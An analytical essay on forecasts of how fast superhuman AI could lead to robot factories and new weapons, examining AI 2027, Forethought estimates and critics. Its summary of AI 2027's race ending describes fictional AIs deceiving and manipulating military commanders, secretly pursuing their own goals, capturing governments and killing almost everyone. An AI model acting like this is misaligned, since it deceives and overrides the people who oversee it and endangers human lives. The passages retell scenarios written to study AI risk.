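# How long from superhuman AI to robot armies and new weapons: the forecasts and their critics

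## What lies between a capable AI and a fielded force

Most forecasts about advanced AI concern when software will program, do research or reason better than people. A smaller group of forecasters also asks how soon afterwards the physical world would change, including when a country with such a system could have new kinds of weapons and millions of robots. Their answers range from a few months to more than a decade.

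Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability. The buildout is the construction of factories, robots and weapons in quantity once that capability exists. The lag between the two determines how long rivals and governments have to respond. A lag of months could let the leading country gain a decisive military advantage before anyone else reacts, while a lag of ten years would leave time to copy the technology, negotiate over it or pass laws about it.

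The lag exists because robots do not copy the way software does. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, but, as Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) points out, even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to reach production in the millions. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

### The steps

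Suppose an AI system designs a better armed drone. Design is probably the step AI can shorten most, since it consists of thinking and simulation. Someone then has to build a prototype and test it by flying it until something breaks, changing the design, and flying it again.

A manufacturer also needs a factory. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) note that putting up the building is less work than installing and checking precision machinery, working out the production process and getting workers who can run it. They estimate that with unlimited money the construction lag, the time between committing resources to a factory and its first output, is six to nine months in China and usually two years or more elsewhere, though an American car plant can switch to a new product in six to ten months. Parts come from other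 factories, which may need to expand too, and a shortage of one kind of gear can hold up an assembly line that is otherwise ready.

Production usually starts slowly. The Pentagon's training university for procurement staff, DAU, sets out the standard American sequence in *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. It runs from requirements through prototyping, design and developmental testing to a small first production run, followed by operational testing, a decision on full-rate production, and deployment in quantity. After delivery, units have to learn to operate and repair the weapon, and commanders have to work out what to do with it.

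The whole sequence is very slow for large American programmes. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, covers 75 major programmes. The 43 that had put a first usable capability into service took about 11 years on average from programme start, and 17 that had not yet done so were expected to take more than 12. These figures are a poor guide to a buildout of robots, because the programmes include submarines, aircraft carriers and satellites, and officials ran them at a peacetime pace. GAO lists immature technology, faulty software and bad test results among the causes of delay. A superhuman engineer might avoid much of that, but would still have to wait for test flights.

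The steps can also overlap. Denain and Rivière assume that workers train while builders finish the factory. A government in a hurry can order the factory before testing ends and accept the risk of having to rebuild the production line if a test goes badly.

### Where the clock starts

Two forecasters can both answer "two years" and still disagree by most of a decade, because they have chosen different first and last days.

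The earliest starting point in common use is the arrival of AI that can take over programming. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, defines an Automated Coder as an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. By August 2026 the group had a more practical definition, which is met when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group's older milestone, the superhuman coder, is more demanding because the AI must match a staff with 30 copies of each coder, all as good as the best one and working 30 times faster.

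Other forecasters start counting from superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within one year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. A forecast of "two years after the superhuman coder" could therefore refer to a date before superintelligence exists.

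Full automation, when AI and robots can do all cognitive and physical work, including making more robots, comes later still. Automated factories can then build more automated factories, and Forethought calls the resulting accelerating growth an industrial explosion. It tentatively estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year once full automation is reached. Before then, Forethought expects a stage in which AI directs human manual workers through sensors and real-time advice, and guesses that this alone might raise physical output about tenfold. A forecast that starts at full automation therefore leaves out a stage in which weapons production might already have grown a great deal.

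Denain and Rivière start their estimate from a working robot. They imagine that robots suddenly become much more capable and that enormous demand follows. They assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, without help from superintelligent AI.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Cotra separates AI research from AI production, which covers chips, power plants and everything else AI systems need to run. Each passes through three stages. At "adequacy", machines can keep some output going without humans. At "parity", losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the humans. At "supremacy", output would rise if the humans left.

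Cotra expects supremacy in research to come first. Reaching the production milestones would then mainly require spreading AI to enough places and manufacturing enough machines for it to operate, so much of the buildout falls between supremacy in research and supremacy in production. Cotra expects every country to depend on an entirely automated military by the time of supremacy in production, so anyone who measures the time to robot armies from that point is assuming they already exist.

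Suppose, for illustration, that full automation comes six years after the superhuman coder. One forecaster expects a robot force two years after the superhuman coder, and another expects it two years after full automation. Both forecasts are "two years", but the dates they predict are six years apart.

### Where the clock stops

A prototype is the earliest endpoint a forecast could use, but it is weak evidence of a fielded force. GAO describes a Navy effort to develop an air-launched hypersonic anti-ship weapon that left a rapid procurement track earlier than planned without delivering any capability.

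The next milestone is a production rate. In AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, superintelligence arrives in late 2027 and factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Denain and Rivière also give only a rate, the annual pace of output three years after demand jumps. A rate at one moment is not the total built, because factories that first reach a million a month in December will have made fewer than twelve million robots that year.

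Others count the total stock. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, debated when AI systems could keep themselves going without people. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics and self-driving cars, expected 10 to 20 years to pass between a humanoid prototype with all the needed abilities and a world with 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots. That looks hopelessly far from the pace in AI 2027, but part of the distance comes from the finishing line. At a steady million robots a month, 100 million would take more than eight years and a billion more than eighty. (In the scenario output keeps growing, so it would get there much sooner.)

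The last stage is fielding, which means delivering a weapon to military units that have the equipment, training and supplies to use it. This can happen long after production. The Department of Defense uses the term "initial operational capability" for the first point at which a properly trained, equipped and supported unit can use the weapon effectively. The Defense Acquisition University adds a later milestone, full operational capability, which can come years afterward, when every unit due to receive the system has it and can use and maintain it.

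Some military equipment is produced but not fielded, so production counts can overstate how much equipment is in the field. In June 2026, GAO reported that thousands of headsets from the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a programme to put digital displays in front of soldiers' eyes, were on their way to storage.

Robots might shorten this last stage. A machine that steers itself needs no trained operator, and engineers can copy what one machine has learned to all the others. But people or other machines still have to transport, charge and repair the robots and supply them with ammunition.

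### A wait, then doubling

Most forecasts of the buildout combine a delay with exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at a fixed interval called the doubling time. It is easy to misjudge how the delay and the growth interact, so an invented example may help.

Suppose a country makes 100,000 robots a year when demand suddenly becomes unlimited. Its factories are already full, so output stays flat until new ones open a year later. If output then doubles every six months, the country will be making 1.6 million robots a year three years after the start, or 400,000 if it doubles every twelve months.

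Output has been growing for only two years. A six-month doubling time multiplies it by 16 over that period, to 1.6 million robots a year, and a twelve-month doubling time multiplies it by 4, to 400,000. In general, annual output after *t* years is 100,000 × 2^((*t* − *w*)/*d*), where *w* is the wait and *d* the doubling time, both in years. The table also varies the wait and gives the total number of robots made over the three years if growth is smooth.

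| Wait for new factories | Doubling time | Annual rate after three years | Total made in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6.4 million | 4.5 million |
| None | 12 months | 800,000 | 1.0 million |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1.6 million | 1.2 million |
| 1 year | 12 months | 400,000 | 530,000 |
| 2 years | 6 months | 400,000 | 420,000 |
| 2 years | 12 months | 200,000 | 340,000 |

The same one-year wait cuts the final production rate to a quarter if output doubles every six months, but only to half if it doubles every twelve. A country that waits two years and then doubles output every six months reaches the same rate at the end of three years as one that waits one year and doubles every twelve months. Chinese and Western construction times differ by more than a year in Denain and Rivière's estimates, so over that period, where the factories are built could matter as much as how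 fast the industry grows once they open.

Over longer periods, the doubling time matters more than the initial wait. Six years after the start, including a one-year wait, the faster industry makes about 100 million robots a year and the slower one 3.2 million. The wait delays every later target by one year, while a longer doubling time adds further delay with each doubling.

The example obscures how much construction must continue after the first new factories open. If a factory takes a year to build and output is to double every six months, capacity has to quadruple within the year, so builders must always have three times the existing capacity under construction. The rest of the economy would have to supply the labour and machinery for that.

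The totals also count every robot made, including those that have since broken. In their debate, Cotra asked whether one could extrapolate if good humanoid bodies were in production and output was doubling each year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. Lee granted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once such growth is under way, but doubted that durability would improve as predictably. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week adds to total production but hardly increases the number of working robots. The same is true of a drone that destroys itself in an attack.

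### What counts as a robot

Cotra's series starts at 1,000 robots a year and would need ten doublings to pass a million. So the starting number matters a great deal, and it depends on what the forecaster counts as a robot.

Denain and Rivière distinguish five kinds of robot: humanoids, four-legged machines, robotic arms like those on factory lines, wheeled robots, and drones. They estimate that in 2025 the world made about 16,000 humanoids and 33 million wheeled robots, most of which were vacuum cleaners. The ratio is about 2,000 to one, or eleven doublings. Annual production passed a million robots long ago if wheeled robots are counted, but if only humanoids are counted, it still had to double six times from its 2025 level.

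Kinds of robot also differ in what they can do. An industrial arm can help make weapons but is fixed in place, while a drone can attack a tank but cannot assemble another drone. Humanoids attract so much attention because most existing tools and workplaces suit the human body, so one machine could in principle work in a factory, drive a truck or carry a rifle. Forethought expects that advantage to fade as engineers redesign equipment without human workers in mind.

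Forethought uses the word in a wider sense than any of the five. A single robot probably could not build a copy of itself, but a whole set of factories, in which machines make parts for other machines, could. Forethought's "robot doubling time" refers to all of that equipment together. It measures how fast an industry grows, and a government could put all, some or none of that industry's output into weapons.

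Even the construction lag depends on the kind of robot. Humanoids and four-legged machines need factories, but Ukraine started making small attack drones in workshops, without traditional factories, and increased production to more than two million a year. Someone who counts drones can therefore expect a large robot force years earlier than someone who counts humanoids, even if they agree about AI and how long factories take to build.

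## Written scenarios: AI 2027 and its successors

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to put dates on a robot buildout. It is a story that narrates the arrival of superintelligence month by month and then follows its effects on factories and armies into the 2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's draft to make it more readable. The team started from the present and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over, repeating this many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

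AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In October 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers warn that its best model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the "race" ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the "slowdown" ending. Robot factories and a military buildup follow in both endings, though on different timetables.

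### The race ending

OpenBrain's AI matches the best human coder in March 2027 and the company's best researchers by August. Superintelligence arrives in December.

In *AI 2027*, a successor model called Agent-5 persuades American commanders in 2028 that China is using AI to develop drones, robots, hypersonic missiles, missile interceptors and a nuclear first strike. It also promises weapons that can withstand anything China makes. The scenario attaches the phrase "within a few months" to this promise, which could mean either that the weapons will arrive in that time or that they will be good enough to beat whatever China can make in that time. Only the first reading gives a delivery date, and the story's next date for large numbers of weapons is 2029.

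To speed up the buildup, both countries create special economic zones, where governments waive the usual rules and an AI acts as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move in for the high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, even on the details of building a factory. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and the rest makes consumer goods and weapons. By the end of 2028, a year after superintelligence, the zones are producing a million new robots a month, apparently counting America and China together.

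By 2029 both powers have insect-sized drones that poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt the insects, new interceptors for intercontinental missiles, and new missiles that are harder to intercept. The two governments then agree to stop the arms race, on the advice of AIs that are secretly pursuing their own goals, but robot production continues. The zones are overcrowded by late 2029, so more open around the world, and by early 2030 the robot economy has also filled large parts of the ocean. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

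In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues list more ideas for weapons. Undersea drones could follow enemy nuclear submarines and attack them all at once; the team guesses that a few thousand would be enough. Small exploding drones that need no radio signal could be light enough for a few spies to smuggle in and launch at a data centre or a base. The other three ideas are software: AI for analysing intelligence, for military command, and for espionage. So a country might gain a great deal militarily long before it could make a million robots a month, and some of that gain would need no factory. But a navy would want to test the drones at sea before relying on them to find every enemy submarine, and the story includes no such trials.

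### The slowdown ending

In the other branch, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and rebuilds from models whose reasoning people can read. By February 2028 it has Safer-3, which is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Safer-3 estimates that it could advance civilisation by decades in a year or two if the economy and the military used it aggressively. The President decides to try to beat China outright, and both countries announce special economic zones.

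Safer-3 designs the new robots very quickly. It still has to experiment, but much less than human engineers would, because it has excellent simulations and data from the large fleets of robots that companies such as Tesla have built by 2027. The delays come from buying and assembling equipment, making the robots and moving them to where they are needed.

Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the United States builds about a million cars a month. They estimate that buying and converting a tenth of the car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, by then valued at $10 trillion, can buy those factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares. The story then projects a million robots a month by the middle of the year. The team does not explain why this is ten times the calculated figure, though the million includes every new kind of robot, among them vehicles and specialised assembly-line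 equipment.

Superintelligence arrives in April. By May the zones are running, the robots match or exceed human dexterity for most movements, and the Pentagon gets first priority. Most of the robots work in factories and on construction sites, and many of these are really stationary machine tools of a new kind. Many others are drones and missiles. The robot army is much smaller than human armies but far more advanced. In July the two countries agree on a treaty. The arms buildup slows over the summer while the number of robots and factories keeps growing, and in 2029 robots become commonplace.

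| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Special economic zones | During 2028 | Announced February 2028, running by May |
| A million robots a month | End of 2028 | Mid-2028 (a projection made in February) |
| New weapons | Both powers heavily armed in 2029 | Small robot army by May 2028 |
| Deal between the US and China | 2029 | July 2028 |

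In AI 2027, robot production reaches a million a month one year after superintelligence in the race ending, but only two or three months after it in the slowdown ending, where AI progresses more slowly. One reason is that factory conversion in the slowdown ending starts in February, before the AI is superintelligent, but even counting from February, the wait is only four or five months. AI 2027 attaches the same footnote about conversion speed to both endings, so the difference probably does not come from a considered view about factories. It is better to treat both dates as uncertain by at least half a year.

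### Why the factories convert so fast

The model for the buildout is the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks and governments redirected raw materials to the military. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine the same thing happening about five times faster. They call this a reasonable guess for what a million superintelligences could manage, allowing for bottlenecks, and add that they are very uncertain. They also acknowledge that assembly lines have never switched this quickly. (The wartime record itself comes later.)

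The extra speed comes mainly from coordination. An AI on each worker's phone explains which piece to install and where, while other copies stay on the phone with every supplier to track each part. As a precedent, the team cites a remark by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. The team says it takes this with a "massive grain of salt" and would otherwise forecast much faster growth.

 

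A data centre is a weak precedent for a robot factory because it consists largely of equipment that other companies already mass-produce. A robot factory has to make a new product, and some of its suppliers have to make parts that nobody has made in volume before. If a gear-cutting machine is late, an AI may find out sooner than a human buyer would, but someone still has to build the machine.

For a single plant, four or five months is not outlandish. Denain and Rivière put the time to switch an American car plant to a new product at six to ten months, with ordinary human managers. It is harder to believe that all the suppliers would switch in the same few months. The estimate also depends heavily on the guess that AI would make conversion five times faster. If AI only doubled the speed, the five months in the slowdown ending would become about a year, or about two years with no speed-up.

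### From conversion to doubling

Once there are no more suitable factories to convert, further growth requires robots to help build new ones. These make better robots, which build more factories. In *AI 2027* this continues until the robot economy is as large as the human one and has to find its own raw materials and energy. By then it has made huge numbers of mining robots and solar panels in preparation.

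The team thinks the zones would double their output in about a year without outside trade, and faster with it. Trade matters most at the beginning, when the zones are small and the human economy has plenty for them to buy or take apart. Later they need more than the human economy can supply. The team broadly agrees with Forethought's analysis and adds some comparisons of its own.

The first comparison is with today's growth. The world economy doubles about every twenty years, and China's has sometimes doubled in less than ten. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the acceleration in their story at about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32-fold, over a few years. That would cut the doubling time from twenty years to about seven and a half months, which fits the claim of "about a year", shortened by trade.

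A second comparison estimates how long a car factory takes to produce its own weight in cars. The Empire State Building weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor, or about 0.13 tons per square foot. At that density, Tesla's factory in Shanghai, with 4.5 million square feet, would weigh about 590,000 tons. It makes 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it would produce its own weight in about five months. The team gives a more cautious figure of less than a year, and notes that a factory is probably lighter per square foot than a skyscraper, which needs stronger supports.

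The calculation is useful as a rough check, but it leaves out most of what a self-reproducing industry would need. It does not count the weight of the plants, mines and power stations that supply the Shanghai factory with steel, batteries, chips and finished parts. If those facilities weigh three times as much as the factory, the time rises from five months to about nineteen. A ton of precision machine tools is also harder to make than a ton of cars. However, a superintelligence might shorten the time by designing lighter machines that do the same job.

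Living things reproduce much faster than this. Populations of plants and insects can double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that even these rates may be slower than the limit, because an organism has to carry everything it needs to copy itself, while an economy can divide the work among specialised machines. They imagine an end point resembling indigestible algae that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months.

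Biology is good evidence that fast reproduction is physically possible, but much weaker evidence about how soon anyone could engineer it, or how quickly an engineered system could make complex products such as missiles. The team partly concedes this. They compare their task to asking the inventors of the steam engine how long a modern car factory would take to make its own weight in cars, and how long it would be before such a factory existed. The second question matters more for a buildout that is supposed to take a year or two.

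They do not expect raw materials to run short. Human-run mines supply the zones at first. By the time the zones outgrow them, AIs have found new deposits, designed robots to mine the seabed and invented better ways to process ore. But new mines take time to build, so this works only if the AIs start building them well before the factories need the ore.

### Friction that appears and then disappears

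Institutions slow things down in the story. In late 2026 the Department of Defense gives OpenBrain more contracts for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow integration. In mid-2028 new medicines are still going through the American drug regulator, the FDA, at a speed the team calls unprecedented but "excruciatingly slow". In the slowdown ending, superintelligent officials help the FDA get cures through faster.

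Weapons face no such delay after 2027. Governments waive the rules inside the zones, commanders put aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop, and unemployed workers fill the jobs. Neither ending shows a weapon failing a test, a production line needing a rebuild, or a military unit learning to use its new equipment.

The story keeps drug approval slow but leaves out weapons testing, which is strange because both depend partly on physical trials. A government can waive a safety review of a missile, but if the missile breaks up in flight, engineers still have to find out why and fly another one. They could skip flight tests if simulations were good enough. The story relies on excellent simulations for robots and may assume them for weapons too.

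Public opposition also has little effect on the factories. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's net approval is around −20% in March 2028 and most voters want AI to stop, but the zones open anyway. In the race ending, the robot economy pollutes so much that it would have met resistance earlier, but by 2030 the AI has captured governments and the media and gets permission to expand. An AI that was equally good at engineering but could not control governments might have to build more slowly.

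### Fast growth before superintelligence

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and they delay its arrival from 2030 to 2040. Companies make their AI research public, and dozens of them catch up with the leaders. The countries also enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", a variation on nuclear mutually assured destruction in which the target is AI hardware.

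The scenario is a recommendation, so the deal in it is not evidence of what will happen. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while everyone else behaves naturally. But the group regards the deal's effects, including growth, as predictions.

In AI Futures Project's economic model, world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even though governments have negotiated severe limits on AI progress and robot production. That is about 70% a year, or a doubling every sixteen months. An interview post on the plan, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), describes growth as "roughly doubling every year". Doubling every year would multiply GDP about 1,000-fold in a decade, so the 200-fold figure is the better one to use. The post adds that only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

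These numbers matter for any forecast that counts time from the arrival of superintelligence. In *AI 2040*, most of the economic buildout happens before then, using weaker AI. Kokotajlo's group evidently thinks that AI well short of superintelligence could run an economy that doubles in sixteen months, about half the speed of the zones in *AI 2027*, and that this economy would grow faster without the plan's limits. GDP is an imperfect measure of industrial growth because it includes software and services as well as factories. But the governments in the plan would hardly need severe limits on robot production if robots were still scarce.

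Governments in *AI 2040* add rules to slow building, whereas in the earlier scenario they remove rules to speed it up. Even with these limits, growth is far faster than any in economic history.

### The starting date moves back to 2027

Since publishing AI 2027, its team has repeatedly revised its forecast of when AI will be capable enough for the takeoff to begin. At publication, 2027 was their most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and found that AI progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they had revised the figure to about 75%, and in August AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%.

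AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly further.

The November update was a much larger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put real progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

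All the update's authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company that reaches this milestone would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. The original scenario places the milestone in August 2027. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The update restores the original starting date for the physical timetable but adds little about the lag that follows. Its methods extrapolate AI research and its automation, such as how much AI speeds up a laboratory's staff, and none of them measures how fast a factory can change its products. Anyone who accepted the race ending's twelve-month lag could again expect a million robots a month around the end of 2028, but their reasons would be the same as in April 2025.

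An earlier start might even lengthen the lag. If superintelligence arrives before the robot industry has grown much, the AI will have fewer machines to learn from and fewer specialised suppliers to expand. The slowdown ending assumes that companies will already have large fleets of robots, and the factories to make them, by 2027, but Denain and Rivière estimated only about 16,000 humanoids for 2025.

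### A slower robot economy

Other scenario writers expect change in the physical economy to take much longer. *Android Dreams* (2025), a robotics scenario, draws on its author's experience at Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot programme, and at the robotics company Dyna. It predicts that AI-controlled robots will account for half of the world's GDP by 2045.

That milestone is close to one in *AI 2027*, where conversion and doubling continue until the robot economy is as large as the human one, and so makes up half of the total. The race ending gives no exact date for this, but it must come by about 2030, when the robot economy has filled the zones and spread across the ocean. The two scenarios therefore reach roughly the same milestone about fifteen years apart.

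Only part of that gap is a disagreement about factories. Both are calendar dates, so a later arrival of capable AI would also push the 2045 date back. *Android Dreams* treats robotics as the hardest domain of AI, which suggests its author expects machines to master physical work well after office work. In *AI 2027*, a superintelligence solves robotics within months because it can do the research itself.

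### What a story can show

A scenario is an unusual kind of evidence because it describes events nobody has observed. It is useful mainly for exposing steps that a more abstract forecast can skip. A growth model can assume that output doubles every year without specifying who does the construction work. Someone writing about 2028 has to specify this, and *AI 2027* gives the work to unemployed people following instructions from their phones. That claim is specific enough for others to dispute or test.

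AI Futures Project uses a version of this method, which it calls "scenario scrutiny", to test policy proposals. This involves writing a detailed, plausible story in which a proposal succeeds. If that is hard, the proposal is probably weaker than it looked. Militaries, intelligence agencies and pandemic planners use scenarios in a similar way.

Dates and numbers also let readers check whether the parts of the story are consistent. In it, the robot economy has filled large parts of the ocean by early 2030. If production is a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubles every seven and a half months, it reaches about 3.5 million a month by early 2030. The total ever built is then under 40 million, about three years of American car production. Factories and solar panels would take up more room than robots, but it is hard to see how they could fill much of the ocean. Growth would have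 to speed up sharply during 2029, and the story does not explain how.

A scenario cannot show how likely its events are. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, because each detail is another thing that has to happen. If a story depends on eight steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has about a 17% chance. The story's general timing may still be right, because other sequences could lead to a robot army around the same date. But the story alone does not show how many of those there are, or how many others end in a long delay.

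Kokotajlo and colleagues think the AI progress they place in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster, so a year of the story could take from ten weeks to five years. They give no comparable range for the factories, where they have less to extrapolate from.

Kokotajlo's past accuracy is some reason to take the team seriously. His August 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, anticipated AI that reasons step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander called it a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. Alexander co-wrote the new scenario, so he is not a neutral judge, but anyone can check the dated predictions. They concern software, spending and trade policy, however, so they offer little help in judging the new scenario's predictions about converted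 factories and robot armies, which begin in 2028.

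## Estimates of how fast robots could reproduce themselves

Once the companies in *AI 2027* run out of car plants to convert, growth depends on how quickly robots can build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion*, a May 2025 Forethought paper by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year.

They call Forethought's note rough research, published for feedback, and say they are "less confident in its methods and conclusions". Most of it is simple arithmetic with round numbers. They assume today's physical technology and cheap, abundant AI that can control a robot as well as a person controls their body. In the comments under the note, one author explained that this AI is as good as top humans but no better.

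### Three stages

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar get their tenfold rise in output by multiplying three gains. The best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker in the same firm, so bringing everyone up to their level would roughly double output. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could move into manual work, which might double the workforce. Multiplying these gains gives twelve, which they round to about ten.

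Multiplying the first two factors probably counts some of the gain twice, since a top firm is productive partly because it already has good workers and modern machines. Extra workers also need equipment, so a shop with twice as many welders needs more welding sets or a night shift. David Manheim argued on Twitter, in posts that a commenter quoted under Forethought's note, that the first factor may be too low because it is based on a normal distribution of productivity. If a few workers are many times better than average, copying their methods could gain far more. Still, a tenfold gain looks high for an economy that has to keep its existing machines.

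In the second stage, robots and other machines gradually take over physical work until they do all of it better than people and can collectively reproduce themselves. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which machines on a near-atomic scale assemble a wide range of products. Smaller things can grow faster because they have more surface area relative to their volume, which lets them take in material more quickly. Several commenters thought a superintelligence would go straight to this third stage, and one author agreed there was some chance of this.

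Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later and go more slowly than the rapid improvement of AI itself. There is much less data on physical tasks than on office work, and collecting more is expensive. Robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years by their estimate, while AI algorithms double every year or less. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

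### Comparing a factory's value with its output

The first of the two calculations compares the value of factories with the value of their annual output. If a factory worth $1 billion makes $1 billion of new equipment a year, it could in principle replicate itself in a year.

Davidson and Hadshar apply this to all American manufacturing. In 2022 it had physical capital worth $5.4 trillion and value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) of $2.6 trillion. Dividing capital by value added gives about two years. The note gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake, but this doesn't affect the ratio. Its summary table also has the fraction upside down.

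They then adjust the two-year doubling time. The calculation leaves out wages, which are roughly half the cost of producing capital, but robots should cost less than workers and automated factories can run all night. Better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They reject a factor of six, which the first-stage gains for workers and firms would justify, as too aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly. The factor of two to four reduces the estimate to six months to a year, which they report as "roughly 1 year or less".

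They treat construction time as a small correction, since some very ambitious projects have finished a factory in under a year. But the correction becomes large if AI makes factories much more productive. Suppose each dollar of working capital produces *g* dollars of new capital a year, and new capital starts work after a lag of *T* years. The steady growth rate *r* then satisfies *r* = *g* × e^(−*rT*), and the doubling time is 0.69/*r* years. The American figures give *g* = 0.48 without AI.

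| Construction lag | No gain from AI | Output doubled by AI | Output quadrupled by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 21 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 1 year | 24 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 2 years | 30 months | 20 months | 14 months |

The top left figure is below two years because new machines immediately help to make more machines. With a one-year lag, the doubling time is 10 to 15 months, close to the estimate of about a year. With the lag of two years or more that Denain and Rivière give for most countries outside China, it rises to 14 to 20 months or longer. Quadrupling productivity cuts the doubling time to a quarter if there is no lag, but only to about half if the lag is two years.

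A more serious weakness is the use of money to stand in for physical reproduction. American manufacturing includes bakeries, drug companies and oil refineries, and a bakery cannot make lathes, however valuable its bread. Only some factories make the machines that other factories need, and those would have to expand first. Like the estimate for Tesla's Shanghai factory, the calculation also leaves out suppliers such as mines and power stations, whose value is not in the $5.4 trillion. The physicist Damon Binder, one of two people whom Davidson and Hadshar thank for suggesting this approach, has since traced such flows between industries and still finds roughly annual doubling, according to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*

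One commenter checked the doubling time using energy instead of prices. Making industrial equipment takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram, and the equipment runs at 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the time a machine needs to put through as much energy as it took to make. The commenter concluded that an industrial system could double in several months to a year. The calculation gives about four months at 10 watts per kilogram but more than three years at 1 watt, and equipment must average above 3 watts per kilogram to double within a year. It also assumes that machines run almost constantly. It suggests that annual doubling is physically possible with roughly today's equipment, provided somebody chooses the equipment for speed.

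### A robot that earns back its price

The second calculation assumes that self-replicating humanoids appear tomorrow, can do any physical task a person can, and cost what humanoids cost now.

An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar multiply this by three because a robot can work day and night, and by two because AI direction would make it as productive as the best workers. By this estimate, a robot would do $240,000 of work a year. Humanoids cost about $30,000 to $150,000 to produce, and Davidson and Hadshar use $100,000. At that price, a robot would pay for itself in five months. It would take six or seven weeks at $30,000 and seven and a half months at $150,000.

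They then argue that five months is too short, partly because a price of $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory. If the maker spreads the cost of a factory over ten years of production, the price of each year's robots includes a tenth of it. A robot population that doubles every year needs a second factory within the year, so the price of that year's robots has to include the factory's full cost, which makes the charge ten times as large. With a two-year doubling time, the charge is only five times as large.

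The authors think two years is long enough for a robot to cover the fivefold rise in factory costs. They say a robot would produce six times as much in two years as in five months, but the ratio is actually 4.8, slightly less than the rise in costs. Their conclusion still holds because the rise applies only to the factory's share of the robot's price. If that share is a fifth, the robot pays for itself and its share of a new factory in about thirteen months. If the factory accounts for the entire price, it takes about two years. The authors' own range after the corrections is one to two years.

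The other correction is for how quickly factories would have to be built. New factories usually take one to two years. The authors say that doubling in five months would mean building them in weeks, about fifty times faster, which would be extremely expensive and perhaps impossible without new technology. Fifty seems too high, since construction could take ten weeks and still leave more than half of the five months for production. But even that would be five to ten times faster than normal.

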